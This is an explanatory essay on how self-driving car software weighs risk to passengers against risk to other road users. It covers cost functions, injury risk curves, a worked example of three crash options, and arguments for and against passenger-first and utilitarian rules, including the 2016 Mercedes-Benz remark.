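# Individualist and utilitarian rules for self-driving cars: how to weigh passengers against other road users

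## What a self-driving car's programmers have to decide

A self-driving car's software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, and nobody expects a human to take over in an emergency. Its programmers have to decide, among other things, how the car distributes risk between its passengers and other road users (pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles). They could have the car put its passengers first. They could have it take whichever action is likely to do the least harm in each situation, counting everyone equally. Or they could look for the general rule that would do the least harm if every car followed it.

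A human driver reacts to an emergency by instinct, in a fraction of a second, but a self-driving car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years before. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a self-driving car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car has three options. It can veer left and go off the bridge, a severe crash that involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus swings back in time, there is no crash, but the bus has drifted so far that it probably will not, and the resulting off-centre collision is more dangerous than the head-on one.

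### How the car picks a path

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides the software into perception, decision-making and control. Perception turns the readings of cameras and other sensors into a picture of what is around the car. The software then estimates the probabilities of where each of those things will be a moment later. A cyclist, for example, will most likely ride straight on but may swing out. The planner then compares possible paths and speeds using a cost function, a formula that scores each option for danger, delay, discomfort and whatever else the programmer has included, and picks the one with the lowest score. Control software converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

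For the danger part of the score, Goodall offers a simple form:

cost of a path = the sum, over every outcome that could follow from it, of (severity of the outcome × probability of the outcome on that path)

The hardest technical work is calculating the paths, outcomes and probabilities, but setting the severities is the hardest part morally because programmers have to rate a dented door, a broken leg and a death on one scale.

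A 2015 Google patent gives an example of such numbers, which is reproduced in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016). A self-driving car is waiting behind a large lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light, and the software evaluates a move into the next lane to see better. The patent assigns a magnitude of 5,000 to being hit by a large lorry, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road. Multiplying each magnitude by the probability of the event (0.01, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent) gives penalties of 0.5, 2 and 1. The magnitudes are only illustrations, but anyone who adopted them would have decided that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

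### Weights that nobody writes down

Programmers who leave the numbers out and tell the car only to avoid collisions still weigh some people's safety against others', because the car's position in its lane affects how much risk each person faces. Suppose the car is driving with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right gives the passengers more room from the lorry, which could crush them, but gives the cyclist less room from the car. Moving left does the reverse. If the programmers keep the car in the middle because a collision of any kind is least likely there, they treat hitting the lorry and hitting the cyclist as equally bad, although the cyclist is far more likely to die in a collision than the passengers are.

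*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes another Google patent, on positioning a car within its lane, which allows for two policies. The car may keep away from a large vehicle for its own safety, even if that brings it closer to a small one, or it may leave extra room for whoever is more vulnerable. According to Goodall, over millions of miles the first policy would mean slightly fewer crashes for lorry drivers and slightly more for drivers of small cars, without any of them having agreed to this.

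### Emergencies and ordinary risk

On the bridge, a crash is almost certain, and the programmer has to decide who will be harmed. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes such emergencies from the dilemmas of normal driving, such as how hard to brake when approaching a crossing where a pedestrian might step out. The programmer has far more freedom in normal driving than in an emergency to trade the chance of a crash against its severity, for example by accepting a slightly higher chance of a mild collision to reduce the chance of a fatal one.

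Each ordinary choice looks trivial, but a fleet of cars makes it many times. If a choice has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a cyclist and the fleet makes it a hundred million times a year, it will kill about ten cyclists annually.

Small changes in the cost function change how a car drives. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran one planner through 683 simulated traffic scenes with three different risk scores. The "egoistic" score counted only the risk from the car's perspective, the "altruistic" score counted only the risk from the perspective of other road users, and the "collective" score averaged the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two stopped and let it pass. Across all the scenes, switching from the egoistic to the collective score raised the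 car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic score produced the highest total risk, because it shifted so much risk onto the car. The other vehicles followed fixed tracks and could not react, so the percentages may not hold on real streets.

### Where a rule sits in a car that learns

A programmer can write a cost function line by line. But many driving systems learn at least part of their behaviour from data, and in those systems the programmer can put a rule in three places.

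One decision is what to reward in reinforcement learning, where software tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car on traffic recorded in six American cities. The car earned 25 points for arriving, lost 10 for hitting another vehicle, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road.

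Li and Okhrin put their explicit ethics in a separate cost function, whose value training has to keep below a set limit. When the cost exceeds the limit, training raises its multiplier, which gives danger more weight relative to speed and progress. In the "ethical" version, the cost combines the average risk to everyone, a penalty for spreading risk unequally and a penalty for the worst harm anyone could suffer. In the "selfish" version, it counts only the risk to the car itself.

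Programmers also have to decide which examples to train the software on. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so software trained on it may learn little about them. Li and Okhrin therefore had their system return more often to the moments whose reward or cost it had predicted worst. A car that learns by copying human drivers will leave cyclists as much or as little room as those drivers do, and Lim and Taeihagh warn that biased data can lead the software to put more risk on some groups of people than on others.

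Finally, programmers can add a separate conventional program that checks each path the learned part proposes and rejects any that breaks a limit. Robotics has long used such checks. Goodall describes one that looks ahead along a robot's path for "inevitable collision states", positions from which every possible movement ends in a crash. Investigators can trace explicit calculations after an accident, and engineers can adjust them. But the checks can only reject paths, so the learned part still chooses among those that pass, using whatever weights it has learned.

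### Three rules

Under the passenger-first rule, the car protects its own passengers before anyone else. A programmer can express this with a passenger weight, a number that the car's planning software multiplies by the harm to a passenger before comparing it with harm to others. A weight of 1 treats everyone equally. A weight of 10 makes one passenger's death count as much as ten deaths outside the car. With a very large weight, harm to other road users affects the choice only when the options are equally safe for the passengers.

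Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best total result, counting everyone equally. Under an act-utilitarian rule, the car takes the action with the least total expected harm in each situation, whoever bears it. If death is the only harm at stake, the car minimises expected deaths, the sum of each affected person's chance of being killed. Adding up chances in this way is a further choice. Krügel and Uhl point out that a utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but may have more than one way of comparing a one-in-two risk of one death with a one-in-three risk of two.

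A rule-utilitarian car follows the general rule that would do the least total harm if all cars followed it and everyone knew about it. Public knowledge matters because people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimised harm case by case would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Once riders knew this, some would stop wearing helmets to avoid being targeted, so a rule-utilitarian has a reason to make the car ignore helmets.

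### Two meanings of "individualist"

The passenger-first rule is individualist because it favours particular individuals, the people in the car. In ethics, "individualist" can also describe the view that every individual has rights others must respect, and that nobody may sacrifice one person for a greater total good. The German Ethics Commission for Automated and Connected Driving took a position close to this second view. According to *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019), the commission placed the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations.

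In a case described by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, a heavy lorry leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. The car should swerve under the passenger-first rule, and also under the act-utilitarian rule, since one death is better than five. On the rights-based view, swerving is wrong because the pedestrian had no part in the danger and the car would be killing one person to rescue others.

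On the rights-based view, it matters how the harm comes about. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car nearby could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting him from the crowd, or it could brake and let him hit the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, even though more people would die. A cost function that counts only deaths would make the car accelerate. A programmer could add a term that makes killing worse than letting die, but would then have to decide how much worse.

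### Trolleys, tunnels and the charge of unreality

The distinction between killing and letting die entered this debate through two cases that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the other, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept the driver killing one person but not the surgeon doing so. Foot explained the difference by saying that the driver must kill either one or five, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the problem in later papers, and philosophers have since devised many variations.

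In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recounts that Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its makers had to program it in advance either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. In 2014 Jason Millar posed the tunnel problem, in which a child trips and falls in the road at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar also asked whether the designer or the person in the car should make that decision. Patrick Lin, in early work on how to program cars for crashes, added a case in which the car can swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman, and will kill both if it does not swerve.

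Critics reply that real cars will hardly ever face such choices. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving fast enough to face a dilemma will rarely have enough control to choose, while one slow enough to choose will rarely face a dilemma. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further, arguing that the car should always brake in a straight line. When an obstacle is already inside the stopping distance, any swerve that would miss it must be so sharp that the car may lose its grip on the road, and an uncontrolled car in a crowded street is more dangerous than a controlled stop. The sensors also will not supply enough detail to show that a particular swerve is worth the risk. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also advises against swerving, even for readers who would divert the trolley in the original trolley problem.

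Davnall's argument is strong for the cases it covers, where the car is the only moving vehicle, but it doesn't settle the case of the bus on the bridge. It also assumes that the car should minimise the total risk to everyone at the scene. If a tree falls across the road and the pavement is the only way round it, a programmer who puts passengers first will want the manoeuvre that is safer for the people in the car, which may not be the one that minimises total risk.

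A separate objection is that trolley cases leave out too much. Their outcomes are certain and everyone in them is equally innocent. On a real road, as Kamm and Antti Kauppinen have both stressed, one party may have caused the danger by driving recklessly and so have a weaker claim to protection. Keeling compares the cases to the ideal gas law, which helps explain real gases even though it describes an imaginary one. On this view, a dilemma with certain outcomes helps show which features of a choice matter, before probabilities complicate it.

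A self-driving car's programmers have to decide what counts as harm, and to whom, even if crash records show that cars never face a forced choice. A car that always brakes in a straight line still needs a speed at which to approach a crossing and a distance to keep from a cyclist, and its programmers cannot calculate the expected harm of either without first making that decision.

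## Estimating the harm to each person

Whichever rule a self-driving car follows, its planner needs two estimates for every path it considers: the chance that each person will be in a collision, and how badly that collision would hurt them. If death is the only harm that counts, the calculation is:

a person's risk of death on a path = chance of a collision involving that person × chance that the collision kills them

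Adding up the results for everyone affected gives the path's expected deaths.

### The chance of a collision

The planner sets its own car's path but has to predict where everyone else will be. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses a neural network for these predictions. For each road user at each future moment, the network gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner then calculates the probability that the car and the road user will overlap.

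Li and Okhrin use a quicker method. Their software first checks whether the car and the other road user would touch if both kept to their most likely paths. If not, it sets the probability of a collision to zero. If they would touch, it measures the distance D between their predicted positions, in standard deviations of the prediction, and takes e^(−D²/2) as the probability. This gives 61 per cent at one standard deviation and 14 per cent at two.

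The first check saves a lot of computing, but it can miss the people a careful driver watches. A child on the kerb will most likely stay there, so the child's most likely path never crosses the car's and the estimated risk is zero. Li and Okhrin's simulations would not have exposed this weakness, because the software did not have to predict whether anyone would step out. The simulations took the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from recordings and added random noise.

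Both planners repeat the calculation for each moment along a path and keep the highest risk. They don't add the risks together, because that would count one possible collision many times.

### From impact to injury

The best single predictor of injury in a crash is the change in a person's speed, which engineers call delta-v. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate it from the masses (m) and speeds (v) of the two parties, A and B, and the angle α between their directions of travel:

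delta-v of A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The passengers may feel little more than the braking.

An S-shaped curve then converts delta-v into harm:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·delta-v − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to a sample of American police-reported crashes, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The result is the probability of an injury of level 3 (serious) or worse on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. The scale grades people by their worst injury, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable).

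Other researchers have published curves for the risk of death. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, studied 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were over-represented in their data, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures. An earlier American curve, in the AAA Foundation's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, uses data from crashes in the 1990s.

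| Pedestrian's risk of death | Impact speed, Monfort and Mueller | Impact speed, AAA Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 25% | 59 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 50% | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 75% | 77 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 90% | 86 km/h | 93 km/h |

The older and newer curves agree in the middle but differ at city traffic speeds. Switching from the older curve to the newer one would cut the estimated risk of death at about 50 km/h from roughly 25 per cent to 10 per cent, even though the actual risk would be the same.

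A pedestrian's risk of injury also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 56 km/h, Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious or fatal injury at 52 per cent for a car with a bonnet of typical height and 90 per cent for a typical pickup truck. A manufacturer knows the shape of its own vehicle, so it can use the risk curve for that shape from the start.

For people inside cars, the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) reproduces British figures for drivers wearing seat belts. In a frontal crash with another car, 3 per cent of drivers die at a delta-v (change in speed) of 48 km/h and 17 per cent at 64 km/h. For drivers hit from the side, the figures are 25 and 85 per cent. The same research gives 7 and 31 per cent for pedestrians hit at those speeds. The driver and pedestrian figures describe different crashes, because a driver only experiences a delta-v of 48 km/h by hitting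 something heavy, such as a wall or another car. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes nearly all the change in speed.

*Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) compared road users' injury risk by closing speed, the speed at which they and the car approach each other. In German crashes with the front of a car, pedestrians faced a 10 per cent risk of serious injury at a closing speed of 29 km/h. Cyclists faced the same risk at 44 km/h, motorcyclists at 48 and drivers of other cars only at 112, which corresponds to two cars meeting head-on at 56 km/h each.

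### A cost table from a patent

A planner can also skip the injury curve and give each kind of accident a fixed cost. The Google patent that priced a lane change behind a lorry, first granted in 2014, does this. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, list seven bad events that could follow if the car moves left to get a better view of the traffic light:

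| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
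| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties for changing lanes add up to 8 if the car is going straight on and 58 if it has to turn right. In the patent, the better view is worth 30, because it raises the chance of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 per cent and knowing the light's state for certain is worth 100. The car changes lanes if the benefit exceeds the penalties by at least 10, so it does so when going straight on (30 − 8 = 22) but not when turning right.

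In this illustrative table, hitting a pedestrian counts as 2,000 times as bad as missing a turn. A car using it would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 of hitting a pedestrian to avoid missing a turn, and few people would approve of that if it were put to them in those terms.

The table also leaves out information needed to apply the rules. It assigns 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian at any speed, though the risk of death at 86 km/h is nine times the risk at 50 km/h. It also gives a collision with an oncoming vehicle a single figure for everybody involved, so a programmer would have to split the harm between the two vehicles before applying a passenger weight.

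### The three-option example

The figures in this example are invented. A self-driving car is carrying two passengers when three pedestrians step out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to stop. One bystander is on the pavement. The car can brake in its lane (A), brake and steer into a wall (B), or brake and steer onto the pavement (C).

| Option | Risk of death, each passenger | Risk of death, each pedestrian | Risk of death, bystander | Expected deaths |
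|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.1% | 20% | 0% | 0.602 |
| B. Brake and steer into the wall | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.23 |
| C. Brake and steer onto the pavement | 0.5% | 1% | 15% | 0.19 |

The totals come from these sums:

A: (2 × 0.001) + (3 × 0.20) = 0.602

B: (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.01) = 0.23

C: (2 × 0.005) + (3 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.15) = 0.19

Each percentage already combines the chance of a collision with the chance that the collision is fatal. The 20 per cent in option A, for example, could come from an 80 per cent chance of hitting each pedestrian and a 25 per cent chance that the impact is fatal. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a 25 per cent risk of death corresponds to an impact at about 59 km/h.

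The expected number of deaths is an average, so it does not show whether deaths tend to occur together. If the three pedestrians in option A live or die independently, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one dies. If they are walking so close together that the car kills all three or none, that chance is only 20 per cent. The expected number of pedestrian deaths is 0.6 in both cases.

### Where the estimates go wrong

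*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) repeats a list of four reasons why a self-driving car may crash: hardware failures, software bugs, perception errors and reasoning errors. The last two also distort the estimates in the table.

The pedestrians may not be there, because software can mistake a reflection or a picture on the side of the van for people. If no one is there, the expected deaths are 0.002 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.16 for C, and braking in lane has the lowest total instead of the highest. A planner can allow for this by weighting the two sets of totals by its confidence in the detection. At 90 per cent confidence, the totals for A, B and C are 0.542, 0.227 and 0.187. At 20 per cent, they are 0.122, 0.206 and 0.166. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, meaning that nine in ten of the detections marked "90 per cent" are real.

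The opposite error is to miss somebody. A fourth pedestrian still hidden behind the van would add 0.20 to the total for A but only 0.01 to B and C. A second bystander in a doorway would add 0.15 to C alone. The planner can count only the people it has detected or been programmed to allow for, so an option that takes the car into an area it can't see well looks safer than it is. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues suggest concentrating laser scans on places such as pedestrian crossings, because missing a pedestrian is far worse than missing a distant vehicle.

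The number of people in each vehicle is another unknown. If the car in the example had one passenger instead of two, the totals for B and C would be 0.13 and 0.185. With four passengers, they would be 0.43 and 0.20. Seat sensors can count the car's own passengers, but not the people in an oncoming bus. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues assigns one risk value to every vehicle, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver.

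People also react to what the car does. If the pedestrians jump back towards the pavement just as the car steers onto it, and their risk in option C rises from 1 to 3 per cent each, the total for C rises from 0.19 to 0.25, which is higher than the total for B. The car has to predict such reactions several seconds ahead, since Goodall notes that a passenger car needs three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded articulated lorry needs eight. He also describes drivers who approach a stationary queue at speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, they look exactly like drivers about to crash into the queue, and a car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous.

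How other road users react depends on what they can see. Tolksdorf and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in another driver's blind spot. The car has a good view of the other vehicle and may rate the situation as safe, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner uses an estimate of how well other people can predict the car's movements, but models of this barely exist yet, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high.

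Even if a car perceived its surroundings perfectly, the injury curves would give only rough estimates. They describe average people in the kinds of crash that researchers have recorded. Minor collisions often go unreported, which makes low speeds look more dangerous than they are. Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues report that earlier curves for cyclists mostly cover frontal impacts. They used German crash records to build a model that covers impacts from most directions.

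The difference between 0.19 and 0.23 in the example is smaller than several of these errors. Most of the errors would not eliminate the difference between either value and 0.602, but a false detection would.

### Deaths, injuries or years of life

Counting only deaths simplifies the calculation but misses most of the harm at city speeds. Monfort and Mueller's curves give a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h about a 10 per cent chance of dying and about a 50 per cent chance of at least a serious injury. A planner that counted only deaths would assign little benefit to slowing from 30 to 20 km/h near a school.

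Including injuries means deciding how many of them equal a death. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death above a lifelong injury, so their harm score treats everything from level 3 upwards alike. The drawback is that a planner has much less reason to brake at high speed than if it used the risk of death alone. Slowing from 86 to 68 km/h cuts a pedestrian's risk of death from 90 to 50 per cent, but it cuts the risk of at least a serious injury, worked out from Monfort and Mueller's formula, only from about 97 to 86 per cent.

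The injury scale is also a poor guide to the long-term effects of an injury. The Road Safety Foundation points out that some level 2 leg injuries are life-changing, and even a level 1 neck injury can have lasting effects.

A programmer could instead count the years of life lost. Suppose the pedestrians in the example are in their eighties and have 8 years left each, while the passengers have 50 each and the bystander has 40. The expected loss is then 4.9 years for A, 10.2 for B and 6.7 for C, so A has the most expected deaths but the fewest expected years lost. Many people would object to a car that treated the old as worth less. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, sex and quality of life, partly to comply with the law in many countries.

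But age also helps predict how fragile somebody is. According to the AAA Foundation, a 70-year-old hit at 40 km/h faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 56 km/h. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, include age, sex and height in their injury estimates for this reason. A planner that ignores age will underestimate the danger to older people. One that uses it case by case could steer towards younger people because they are more likely to survive, the same problem that arises with motorcycle helmets. A programmer could avoid both problems by applying the risk curve for older people to everyone outside the car, which would make the car more cautious around all of them.

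## Writing a rule that puts the passengers first

A programmer can put the passengers first in two ways. Under strict priority, the planner picks the path with the lowest risk to the passengers and uses other people's risk only to break a tie. With a high passenger weight, the planner counts everyone's risk but gives the passengers' risk far more weight.

### Strict priority

The code needs three steps:

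1. For each path, add up the passengers' risks of death.
2. Keep the path with the lowest total, and any that tie with it.
3. Among those, take the path with the lowest total risk to other road users.

In the three-option example, the passengers' total expected deaths are 0.002 for braking in lane (A), 0.20 for steering into the wall (B) and 0.01 for steering onto the pavement (C), so the car brakes in its lane. Each passenger's risk stays at 0.1 per cent. Expected deaths outside the car are 0.60, all among the three pedestrians, compared with 0.18 if the car had steered onto the pavement. Braking therefore adds 0.42 expected deaths outside the car to avoid 0.008 among the passengers.

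The second step leaves unstated a decision the programmer has to make, which is how large a difference in passenger risk the planner should ignore. Without this tolerance, the third step would hardly ever run, because the planner calculates risks to many decimal places and two paths almost never tie exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points per passenger, the car still brakes in lane. With 0.5 points, A and C count as tied and the car steers onto the pavement.

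Delay is a bigger problem. The safest speed for the passengers is often very low, so the programmer has to let the car give up some of their safety to make progress. If the planner scores delay together with passenger risk in the first step, delay also outranks everyone else's safety, and the car will endanger a cyclist to save its passengers a second. If the planner considers delay last, the car barely moves. Strict priority therefore works only in emergencies, when arriving on time no longer matters, and the programmer needs another rule for ordinary driving.

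### A high passenger weight

A weight avoids these problems because the planner puts everything on one scale. Leaving out delay and comfort, the formula is:

cost of a path = (passenger weight × passengers' expected deaths) + other road users' expected deaths

With a weight of 100, the costs are 0.80 for A, 20.03 for B and 1.18 for C, so the car chooses A and brakes in lane, as it does under strict priority. Any weight above 52.5 gives the same result, because A and C cost the same at 52.5 (52.5 × 0.008 = 0.42). Smaller weights give compromises with the utilitarian rules.

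The two versions give different results when the danger to people outside the car grows. Suppose braking in lane left each pedestrian with a 50 per cent risk of death instead of 20. A car that gave its passengers a weight of 100 would now steer onto the pavement (1.18 against 1.70). Under strict priority, the car would still brake in lane, however many pedestrians there were.

### The Mercedes-Benz statement

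In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager in charge of driver assistance and active safety, appeared to promise a rule that puts passengers first in an interview with *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reprints the passage, in which the magazine reported that all the company's future self-driving cars would prioritise the people they carry. "Save the one in the car," von Hugo said, if that is the one death you are sure you can prevent. Carsales' *Save the driver, says Benz* carried the same quotation.

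After a public outcry, Mercedes' parent company, Daimler, said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. It said that programmers and automated systems were not "entitled to weigh the value of human lives", that the company had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law did not allow a decision for one person and against another. Daimler's engineers aimed to avoid dilemmas by making the cars drive cautiously. Bailiwick Express quotes the company as saying that the remarks were taken "out of context", which is a different complaint. *Car and Driver* had not heard from Mercedes about any error when Jalopnik asked.

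The episode is weak evidence of what carmakers will do, since one manager gave an answer at a motor show and the company withdrew it. The clarification doesn't show how the cars would drive either. Daimler promised the highest possible level of safety for all road users, but its programmers still have to choose how much room to leave a lorry and how much to leave a cyclist.

### One car or the maker's whole fleet

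"The one in the car" is also ambiguous when a maker has many cars on the road. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) turns von Hugo's remark into a formal rule. The rule forbids any action that makes someone inside the car certain to die, unless that person would die whatever the car did.

This rule protects passengers less than it seems to. In the three-option example, none of the options is certain to kill a passenger, so the rule would permit all three, even the wall with its 10 per cent risk. A programmer who wants to protect passengers from risk needs a rule that takes probabilities into account.

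Naumov and Yew then imagine four pedestrians stranded on a four-lane road. Two self-driving cars are heading towards them, too close to stop. Each car can pull left, go straight on, or pull right into a bus. If both cars pull left, or both go straight on, the pedestrians die. If one pulls left and the other goes straight on, the cars collide and their passengers die. A car that pulls right kills its own passengers and some of the people on the bus.

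The rule forbids each car to hit a bus, because its own passengers would certainly die. It allows a car to pull left or go straight on, because whether its passengers die depends on what the other car does. Suppose both cars come from the same maker and decide together. If the rule applies to each car separately, it still allows them to choose to collide, since neither car's move on its own makes a passenger's death certain. If it applies to the pair, it forbids them to collide, so they have to make the same move and kill the pedestrians.

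Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant his rule to apply to each car separately. If it applied to the whole fleet, one Mercedes could sacrifice its passenger to save two people in another, and the buyer of the first car would not get the protection the remark seemed to promise. A maker that minimised deaths across its fleet would in effect apply the act-utilitarian rule only to its own customers.

### Four arguments for favouring passengers

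The simplest argument is that people may prefer their own lives. Few people think that a driver has a duty to steer into a wall to save strangers, and if she may refuse, perhaps her car may refuse on her behalf. This is a good reason not to choose option B, which gives each passenger a one-in-ten chance of dying. It is a much weaker reason for rejecting a small risk. Compared with braking, option C adds 0.4 percentage points to each passenger's risk and takes 19 points off each pedestrian's. (It also puts a bystander in danger, which is a separate objection to C and has nothing to do with favouring passengers.)

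The right to refuse a sacrifice also doesn't include a right to kill others to avoid it. People forgive a driver who swerves in panic, but a programmer has months to think and so lacks that excuse. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, adds that nobody could plausibly argue that everyone else should have harm-minimising cars while they have one that protects them. If one person may set a car to put its passengers first, everyone may, and the results of everyone doing so are relevant to who should set the rule.

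A second argument is that a carmaker owes more to its customers than to strangers, as doctors and lawyers do to their clients. But such duties have limits. A surgeon may not kill someone for their organs, even to save five dying patients. A carmaker can build a sound car, be honest about how it drives and repair its faults without moving any risk onto people outside it.

It is also unclear who the customer is. In a robotaxi, a company may buy the car, an adult may pay for the ride, and a child in the back seat pays nothing. If payment created the duty, the child would be owed less protection than the adult, which hardly anyone would accept. If being inside the car creates it, the argument no longer rests on a sale and needs another reason why a person's position should matter so much.

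Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, quotes von Hugo's own argument that if you sacrifice the car, you don't know what happens afterwards to the people you have saved, "so you save the ones you know you can save." Morris finds this persuasive because crashes are chaotic and the car has the most control over what happens to its own passengers.

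The car has more information about its passengers than about other road users, because its seat sensors can count them and its maker has crash-tested the body around them. A planner can account for this difference in its probabilities. Suppose that steering onto the pavement might fail to help the pedestrians, leaving each with the original 20 per cent risk, while the passengers and the bystander bear the full added risk. If everyone counts equally, steering (C) still beats braking in lane (A) when its chance of working is above 28 per cent. Below that, the utilitarian car would brake in lane too. Giving passengers extra weight as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

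The last argument is that people will not buy a car that doesn't put its passengers first. Morris expected passenger priority to make the cars more attractive, but survey evidence is mixed. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) reports a Chinese survey of 460 people in which 41.5 per cent said they would buy a car that always protected its owner and 44.1 per cent said they would buy a utilitarian one. Von Hugo's remark also outraged members of the public, though Nyholm suggests that they may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes buyers.

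Even if the sales prediction is right, it doesn't show that putting passengers first is fair. It supports the rule morally only if passenger-first cars would also save lives overall by drawing people away from more dangerous human driving. That argument is utilitarian, and it would justify giving passengers only as much priority as buyers insisted on.

### Who brings the danger

The main reply to these arguments is that the passengers create the danger and the pedestrian gains nothing from it. A person who crosses town in a 1,500 kg car gets a quicker, drier journey but puts others at risk, including people on foot who endanger nobody. On this view, a rule that shifts still more of the risk onto pedestrians makes them bear it for somebody else's convenience. Nyholm mentions a related argument by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who hold that how involved people are in a risky traffic situation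 should affect their rights.

The reply is strongest for the bystander on the pavement, who did nothing to create the emergency. It is weaker for the three pedestrians, who stepped out from behind a van, though their carelessness hardly justifies valuing each of their lives at a fiftieth of a passenger's. It has little force when the choice is between two cars, because both sets of passengers chose to travel that way.

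Pedestrians do benefit from traffic, through deliveries and ambulances, and most of them ride in cars on other days. A defender of the passenger-first rule can cite both facts, but they only support allowing cars on the road. A city gets its deliveries whether the passenger weight is 1 or 100. A better defence is that passengers may be innocent too, such as a child who did not choose the journey or a robotaxi passenger who did not choose the software. That is a reason to count passengers equally with other people, but not to count them for more.

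### When drivers bought protection at others' expense

People have long protected themselves on the road in ways that endanger others. American drivers have been moving from cars to light trucks (SUVs, pickups and vans), partly because families believe that larger vehicles are safer for the people in them. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that every million light trucks that replaced cars caused between 34 and 93 more deaths a year among car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

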